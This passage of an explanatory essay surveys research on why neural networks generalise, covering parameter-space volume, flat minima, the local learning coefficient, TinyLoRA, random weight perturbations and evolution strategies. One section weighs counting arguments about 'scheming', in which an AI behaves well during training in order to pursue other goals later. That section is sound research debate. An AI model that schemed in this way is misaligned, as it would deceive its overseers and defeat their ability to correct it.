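Physicists have methods for measuring such tiny volumes. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied one to a small network that classifies points in a spiral pattern. Entropy here means the logarithm of the volume. Among networks with no training errors, those that together filled the most volume had very high accuracy on new points, and this accuracy rose with network depth.

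In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (2025), Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended this to other tasks and to networks with between 116 and about a million parameters. They simulated the weights as moving particles to estimate how much volume belonged to each combination of training loss and performance on new data. At low training loss, most of the volume often belonged to networks that did at least as well on new data as carefully trained ones. The journal version, *High entropy advantage in neural networks generalizability* (2026), reports that the advantage was larger in narrower networks and, in one task, disappeared in sufficiently wide ones.

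Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the conflict with Peleg and Hein. They tested networks with 75,958 to 151,862 weights, each either 1 or −1, on 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes. A network with $N$ such weights has $2^N$ possible settings, so the volume of a region is the number of settings in it.

To estimate the counts, they used the Wang–Landau algorithm. It wanders from network to network by flipping a few weights at a time, typically three to nine, and keeps a running estimate $g$ of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It accepts a move with probability

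$$\min\left(1, \frac{g_{\text{old}}}{g_{\text{new}}}\right),$$

so it readily moves to rare combinations and often refuses to return to common ones. After each step, it raises the estimate for its current combination slightly. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are close to the true relative counts. Some runs took almost a billion steps per walker and more than three weeks.

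For the smallest network, the most common accuracy among all settings that fitted the training data was well below that of gradient descent:

| Images | Training examples | Most common accuracy | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

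The gap was smaller with 600 examples than with 30 for all three networks and both kinds of image, but it never closed. With 600 examples, gradient descent on the full training set was still 5.4 to 13.5 points ahead. For the deeper network on digits, the gap was larger with 600 examples than with 300.

The reconciliation looks weaker if we compare error counts instead of percentage points. With 30 training digits, the typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many errors on new images as one trained by gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. For clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. One of Yang and colleagues' tasks also had only 40 training points, so the amount of data can't be the whole explanation.

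Volume still accounts for much of the generalisation. Without gradient descent, a typical network that fitted 600 digits got 75 per cent of new ones right, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among ten classes. Gradient descent added another 13.5 points. We do not know how these shares would change for large networks with ordinary weights.

Theory suggests that the answer depends on a network's shape. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander et al., 2025) studies matrix factorisation, a simplified setting in which the network is a product of adjustable matrices. It proves that the volume hypothesis fails in this setting when the network is wide compared with its depth, and holds when it is deep compared with its width. The first result agrees with Peleg and Hein, who found that extra width helped only gradient descent. The second is harder to reconcile with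 their finding that depth made guessed networks worse.

### Flat and sharp minima

Research on volume grew out of an older idea about flatness. In 1997 Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that flat minima, where the weights can change a lot without raising the loss much, generalise better than sharp ones. The weights at a flat minimum need less precision, so the network has a shorter description.

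Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, found that larger volume does not go with better generalization when the networks being compared were trained on different amounts of data. They trained some networks on 60 handwritten digits and others on all 60,000. They measured the volume around each network using only the loss on the 60 digits, which both kinds fitted. The networks trained on 60 digits had much larger volumes but classified only 67.5 per cent of new digits correctly, compared with 97.7 per cent for the others.

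So the better solutions existed, but in regions too small for training on 60 digits to find. This contradicts the idea that flat minima generalise best, but it supports the claim that training tends to find large regions. As Fan and colleagues added training data, nearly all the regions shrank. The large ones around poor solutions shrank fastest, until the regions around the better solutions were the largest.

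For image classifiers, the farthest distance they could move from a newly trained network before the loss crossed a threshold followed a power law in the number of training examples $D$:

$$r_{\max} \propto D^{\alpha}.$$

For one network trained on digits, $\alpha$ was −0.18, so a thousand times as much data cut the distance to about 28 per cent of its former value. In thousands of dimensions, that reduces the volume enormously.

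Most sharp minima are bad, so looking for them wouldn't help. Adding mislabelled images to the training set shrank the region of parameter space that the solution filled more than adding the same number of correctly labelled ones. With the training data fixed, flatter solutions tended to generalise better. A training method that seeks flat regions found larger volumes than ordinary training and modestly improved accuracy.

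Grokking complicates any simple link between volume and rules. When Fan and colleagues trained networks on arithmetic modulo 97, the volume around each network shrank steadily, while its accuracy on new questions stayed flat and then jumped. The network that had learned the rule was in a smaller region than the one that had memorised its training data. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* gives nearly the opposite account. It compares training to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes glass. The weights get trapped in small regions where the network doesn't generalise, and they escape slowly.

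Both could be right, because Fan and colleagues measured the region that straight lines from one network can reach, whereas the glass account concerns the total volume of all networks with a given performance. A rule might occupy many narrow regions whose combined volume is larger than that of the wider regions around memorised solutions. Fan and colleagues suggest something like this for their arithmetic networks, but they haven't counted the regions. A short rule can also require precise weights, so flatness is at best a loose measure of simplicity.

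### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, looks at how fast a region shrinks as the limit on the loss becomes stricter. Let $V(c)$ be the volume near a minimum in which the loss is at most $c$ above its lowest value. For small $c$,

$$V(c) \sim c^{\lambda},$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient.

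An example with two weights shows what $\lambda$ measures. If the loss is $u^2+v^2$, the region is a disc with area $\pi c$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $(uv-3)^2$, as in the toy network, the region is a strip along the curve $uv=3$ with width proportional to $\sqrt c$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. Making $c$ a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc to a hundredth of its area but the strip only to a tenth. A loss shaped like an ordinary bowl in $N$ dimensions has $\lambda = N/2$, and directions that leave the loss unchanged lower $\lambda$. In this sense, $2\lambda$ is the number of parameters the solution effectively uses.

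*Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introductory essay, explains how the theory trades accuracy against this kind of complexity. With $n$ training examples, an ideal Bayesian learner favours the region with the lowest value of approximately

$$nL + \lambda \ln n,$$

where $L$ is the average loss per example. Suppose one solution has a loss that is 0.01 higher than another's, but its $\lambda$ is lower by 50. The simpler solution wins until there are about 55,000 examples, and then the more accurate one takes over. The learner can therefore switch abruptly from one kind of solution to another as data accumulates, and researchers have seen such switches in small models.

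The essay's greatest source of doubt is that gradient descent isn't an ideal Bayesian learner. The coefficient is also very hard to calculate exactly for realistic networks, although researchers can estimate it by sampling. It measures only how quickly a region shrinks, so two regions with the same coefficient can have very different volumes.

Scherlis and Belrose found that the local volume for Pythia 31M shrank about as fast as it would in a quadratic bowl, with an exponent near $N/2$. Studies of the local learning coefficient usually find lower exponents. Scherlis and Belrose think the results differ because they compared predictions instead of training loss, or because the distribution of starting weights cuts off the flat directions.

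### Counting arguments about scheming

Some predictions about future AI rest on similar reasoning. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Joe Carlsmith, who studies AI risk, discussed such an argument for scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer, while an AI that values good behavior for its own sake needs a fairly specific goal. On this argument, there are "more" schemers, so we might expect training to produce one.

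Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody of the counting argument. Their example is a network trained on 992 sums of two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible answers, so about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ functions get all 992 training sums right. Nearly all of them give nonsense on other sums, so by the same reasoning the network should fail on new sums, yet such networks do generalise.

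The poisoned networks fail in this way, but training without poison doesn't produce such networks. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when nothing favours one over another. The probabilities then depend on how one divides up the possibilities. For the single neuron above, each constant function has a probability of 7 per cent if the neuron's 14 functions are equally likely, but 27 per cent if its weight settings are equally likely.

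Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that the parody should count programs instead of functions. Suppose all programs are strings of the same length, and a short program ignores the bits after its end. A rule that needs 100 bits then has $2^{100}$ times as many versions as a memorised table that needs 200. This way of counting favours rules over memorisation, which matches what happens in practice.

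Hubinger argued that the same count could favour schemers. Suppose two AIs have the same knowledge and planning ability and differ only in their goals. If specifying an acceptable goal takes 100 bits, and specifying that the goal is long-term takes 80 and leaves the rest open, schemers outnumber the others by $2^{20}$, about a million to one. The conclusion depends entirely on the second number being smaller, and nobody has measured either. Belrose objected that giving short programs exponentially more weight is a substantive assumption, not indifference, and that neural networks aren't programs of this kind.

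Carlsmith defended a looser version. Suppose a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and all you know is that Bob ate out. You would probably guess Chinese. Learning that Bob prefers golf to the cinema, although the town has more cinemas than golf courses, tells you little about where he eats. Similarly, knowing that training avoids overfitting tells you little about whether it produces schemers, unless the same preference explains both. If that preference is for simplicity, you still have to find out whether schemers are simpler than non-schemers.

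The parody is a good objection to arguments that count functions, but it doesn't apply to those that count programs or weight settings. Nor does it justify Belrose and Pope's own estimate that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, because removing one argument for scheming isn't evidence against it. They also suggest that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, which would make an AI that suddenly changes its behaviour less likely, but they present this evidence only briefly.

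Counting weight settings is the most relevant version, because training adjusts weights. It requires knowing what share of all settings produces each kind of AI, and nobody has estimated this for schemers. Measuring the neighbourhood of one example of each kind wouldn't be enough, since any number of other neighbourhoods could produce the same kind. Even reliable estimates of these shares might not let us predict what training produces. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, gradient descent regularly found networks that were rare among those that fitted the data.

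## What small and random changes to the weights do

Peleg and Hein's experiments showed that guessing all of a network's weights at random works only on very small tasks. Improving a network that has already learned something is much easier. Researchers have improved large language models by adjusting a few numbers, and even by adding random noise to the weights. If so little new information is enough to improve a model, most of what it needs must already be in its weights.

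### How many directions a task needs

*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) defines a task's intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of random directions in which training can still succeed. In its simplest example, 1,000 weights fall into ten groups of 100. The first group must add up to 1, the next to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave the weights free to move in 990 directions. A random ten-dimensional slice through the space almost certainly contains a solution, while a nine-dimensional one almost certainly doesn't. Similarly, in ordinary space, a random line almost always meets a given plane but misses a given line.

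For real networks, they fixed the random starting weights $\theta_0$ and a random matrix $P$, and trained only the short list of numbers $z$ in

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz.$$

They lengthened $z$ until the network reached 90 per cent of its usual accuracy. For a network with 199,210 weights that read handwritten digits, $z$ needed about 750 numbers. Across 20 networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, the required length varied only by a factor of 1.33, so the extra weights mostly added freedom in how to solve the task.

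To memorise random labels for 50,000 images, a network needed about 190,000 numbers, roughly 250 times as many as it needed for the true labels. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first is based on accuracy on training images and the second on accuracy on new ones. The method also gives only a loose upper limit on description length, since it uses 3.8 numbers, or 122 bits, for each random label, which contains 3.3 bits of information.

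*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to language models after pretraining, their initial training on general text. RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, needed only 207 directions to learn to judge whether two sentences mean the same. This standard is lenient, since a model passes with 76.5 per cent accuracy if full fine-tuning reaches 85, and guessing on a yes-or-no question gets half right. The trends are more informative, with the number of directions falling steadily during pretraining and larger models generally needing fewer. Pretraining had evidently built most of what these tasks require, although it never included them.

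### Thirteen numbers for 7.6 billion weights

Engineers often fine-tune models with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and add the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, the smallest adapter has 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Llama 3 8B has so many matrices that even its smallest LoRA has about 3 million numbers.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this drastically with a method called TinyLoRA. (Morris also led the study that measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter.) The new matrix is

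$$W' = W + US\left(\sum_i v_i P_i\right)V^\top.$$

$U$, $S$ and $V$ come from $W$. They describe the two input directions to which $W$ responds most strongly, the matching output directions, and the strength of each response. Each $P_i$ is a fixed two-by-two table of random numbers. Training adjusts only the $v_i$, each of which scales a fixed change to $W$.

One adjustable number can also control many matrices. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 196 matrices of this kind, so giving each its own number takes 196 numbers, while sharing each number among up to 16 matrices takes 13. Changing these 13 numbers shifts most of the model's 7.6 billion weights at once.

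The researchers trained the dials by reinforcement learning on school maths word problems from GSM8K. The model wrote four solutions to each problem, a program checked the final answers, and training made the correct solutions more probable. Accuracy rose from 76 per cent to 91 per cent when they trained 13 numbers, and to 95 per cent when they trained 120. Supervised training, in which the model learns to predict supplied solutions word for word, reached only 83 per cent with 13 numbers and 84 per cent with 120.

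Morris and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how much the model has to learn. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information per attempt, whereas supervised training on a supplied solution also makes the model learn many details of wording that don't affect whether the answer is right.

### What 208 bits can hold

At 16 bits each, 13 numbers take 26 bytes, or 208 bits, enough to store 23 museum founding years at about 9 bits each. GSM8K's test has 1,319 problems, so a gain of 15 percentage points means about 200 more right answers, or about one bit of update for each. That is too little to store the answers or much of a method for finding them, so the gain must come mostly from abilities the model already had.

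Much of the 15-point gain could come from the model learning to give answers in the form that the checker expected. In a different set-up, Morris and colleagues list the same model at 88.2 per cent on GSM8K before any training, and training 13 numbers raised this only to 91.8. The 12-point difference between the two starting scores can't reflect a difference in ability, because the weights were identical.

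Formatting is less likely to explain the whole gain on harder tests. Training 13 numbers raised the average score on six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, and full fine-tuning raised it to 55.2. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to write longer solutions, which would let it use intermediate results it couldn't compute in one pass.

The gains also depend on the model family. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, and hardly improved with fewer than five. One possible reason is that Qwen's pretraining included similar problems, in which case the update might help the model recall stored solutions. The 208-bit argument shows that the model already contained the necessary information, but not whether that information was learned algorithms, heuristics or stored text.

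With so few dials, training doesn't need a gradient. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026), in *How Low Can You Go*, tried various settings of the dials, scored each on a random batch of problems, and fitted a smooth surface through the scores to choose the next setting. With at most four dials, this method matched or beat reinforcement learning in ten models from four families, using about 30 per cent of the computation. Qwen again stood out when there were two dials. The search beat reinforcement learning on GSM8K by 4.9 points in Qwen2.5-7B, but by no more than 0.2 in comparable Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models.

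### A guarantee for new problems

Small updates also allow a mathematical guarantee. There are only $2^C$ possible updates of $C$ bits. If $C$ is small compared with the number of training problems $m$, it is unlikely that any of these updates does much better on the training problems than on new ones by luck. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, accuracy on new problems is no lower than training accuracy minus approximately

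$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

provided that one samples many answers to each problem. For a 208-bit update and GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, this penalty is about 10 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. For a LoRA with 3 million numbers, it would be thousands of points, which guarantees nothing.

The proof holds for any method of finding the update. Zhu and colleagues trained a large adapter by reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA to imitate it and rounded each of its numbers to one of five levels. They did this with Qwen3.5-4B for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy and 6 to 11 points below the tuned model's measured accuracy.

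The guarantee covers only new problems from the same source as the training problems. It also assumes that the original model didn't depend on the training problems, which could be false if its pretraining data contained them.

### Random guessing near a trained model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, went further and changed all the weights at random. They define the solution density as the chance that such a change improves a model's score $s$ by at least a margin $m$:

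$$\delta(m) = \Pr[s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta)+m].$$

$\epsilon$ is a list of random numbers, one per weight, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The density is the fraction of these random changes that are improvements, so at a density of 1 in 100, it takes about 100 guesses to find one. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the density rose with size.

Small changes to an untrained network's random weights bring no such improvements, because they produce another network that can't do the task. Good solutions exist, but they are far away and fill a tiny share of the space. Gan and Isola showed how training changes this, using small networks that continue curves. When they randomly changed the weights of an untrained network, its predictions hardly varied. When they changed the weights of a network trained on waves, straight lines and other shapes, it produced many different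 continuations, some of them close to the right one. A network trained only on straight lines already continued them almost perfectly, so random changes didn't improve it.

RandOpt, a method for language models, makes up to 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model, scores each on a small set of problems, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers to new problems by vote. It mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods that used the same amount of training computation. But RandOpt combined 50 answers per problem in this comparison, while the standard methods gave only one. Voting also improved the standard methods, and RandOpt did much worse with a single model.

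Gan and Isola also examined where the gain came from in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K. Among the newly correct answers, problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format made up 19.0 per cent of the test set, and problems it had got wrong made up another 12.3 per cent. Formatting therefore accounts for about three-fifths of the newly correct answers.

The rest of the gain may not require better models nearby either. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, left the weights alone and added a random number to the score of each token in the vocabulary. Each set of random numbers stayed the same for every word and every problem. They then selected the best 50 sets and let them vote, as in RandOpt. They also tried ordinary voting, in which the unchanged model answers 50 times with some randomness in its choice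 of words. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, accuracy in per cent was as follows:

| Test | Original model | Random weights | Random token scores | Ordinary voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (number puzzles) | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench (harder problems) | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
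| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |

The random token scores did about as well as the random weights, with a fifth as many guesses. For strong models, most of the gain comes from voting over varied answers. Weaker models also benefit from the selection step, because most of their random variants are too unreliable to include in the vote. Dufour and colleagues don't rule out useful structure in the weights around a trained model, but RandOpt's success is no longer good evidence for it. Their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

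### Why improvements are common near some models

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, November 2026) proposes a reason why random changes help some models more than others. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, fine-tuning with LoRA moved the activations in nearly the same direction for every input, with an average cosine of 0.91. The researchers therefore trained one list of numbers per layer and added it to the activations for every input. This constant shift reached an average accuracy of 74.6 per cent, compared with 74.5 for LoRA and 62.0 for the original models. Because the shift is the same for every question, any difference in how a model handles two questions must come from its original weights.

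The researchers then rotated and rescaled the shifts to see how far each could change before it lost half its benefit. The more a shift can vary and still work, the more likely a random change to the weights should be to have a similar effect. They tested this on nine behaviours, such as answering in a particular language. Random search never found an improvement where the range of working shifts was narrowest, but found one 17 per cent of the time in the quarter of cases with the widest range. This is only modest support for the explanation, because in ten of the 18 models the search found no improvement for any of the nine behaviours.

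They also tested when the underlying abilities appear, using saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of pretraining. After 9 billion tokens, a shift raised text classification accuracy from 57 to 86 per cent. On science questions, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until pretraining had reached 105 billion tokens, because a shift can only draw on abilities the model has already learned.

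However, a constant shift can also store new information. The shifts learned an arbitrary table of words as well as LoRA did, though no model could have known the table beforehand. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a shift has about 40,000 numbers, or 640,000 bits at 16 bits each, which is more than enough to store a table. A gain from a constant shift is therefore much weaker evidence that the model already had the ability than a gain from 13 numbers.

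### Better models from worse copies

Evolution strategies also try random changes, but they average the changes instead of picking winners. At each step, the method makes $N$ copies of the model, adds a different list of random numbers $\epsilon_i$ to each copy's weights, and scores the copies. It then moves the original model by

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

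where $Z_i$ is how many standard deviations copy $i$ scored above or below the average, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Copies that score below average count negatively, so the model moves away from their changes.

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026), Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues used this method with 30 copies to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to solve small Sudoku puzzles. Early in training, a substantial share of the copies did better than the original. Later, every copy did worse than the original, yet the model kept improving.

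The model's score is like height on a ridge that rises gently ahead and falls away on both sides. In a space with 7 billion dimensions, a random change is almost entirely sideways, because random directions are nearly at right angles to the direction of improvement. The changes also all have almost exactly the same length, about 84 if each weight changes by about 0.001. Every copy therefore loses about the same amount by going sideways, and the remaining differences in score show which copies also went slightly forwards.

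Suppose a copy's score changes by its forward distance minus a thousandth of its squared sideways distance. Two copies each move 100 units sideways, in unrelated directions, while one also moves 1 unit forwards and the other 1 unit backwards. Their scores change by 1 − 10 = −9 and −1 − 10 = −11, so both are worse than the original. Subtracting the worse copy's change in weights from the better copy's and halving the result leaves the forward part at 1 but reduces the sideways part to about 71, because the two sideways movements are at right angles.

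This combined change would still lower the score by 4. But a tenth of it goes 0.1 forwards and 7.1 sideways, which raises the score by 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05. The gain is proportional to the step's length and the loss to the square of its length, so shrinking a step reduces the loss more than the gain. A tenth of the better copy's change alone would leave the score unchanged, since 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

With 30 copies, averaging reduces the sideways part much further. At Dailey and colleagues' settings, the final step is about 11 times shorter than a single random change, so it causes only about 1/120 as much sideways loss. They also tried applying only the best of the 30 changes, scaled down to the same length as the final step. The model improved, but less than with the average.

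Smaller random changes produced some copies that beat the original, but training made less progress. A tiny change to the weights can flip a puzzle between solved and unsolved almost at random. When the copies differ very little, this noise hides which of them improved.

Even after averaging, the model moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one. It can still improve because the loss hardly changes in most of those directions. Dailey and colleagues found the same result in an image classifier with 60,000 weights that started from random values, so it doesn't depend on pretraining.
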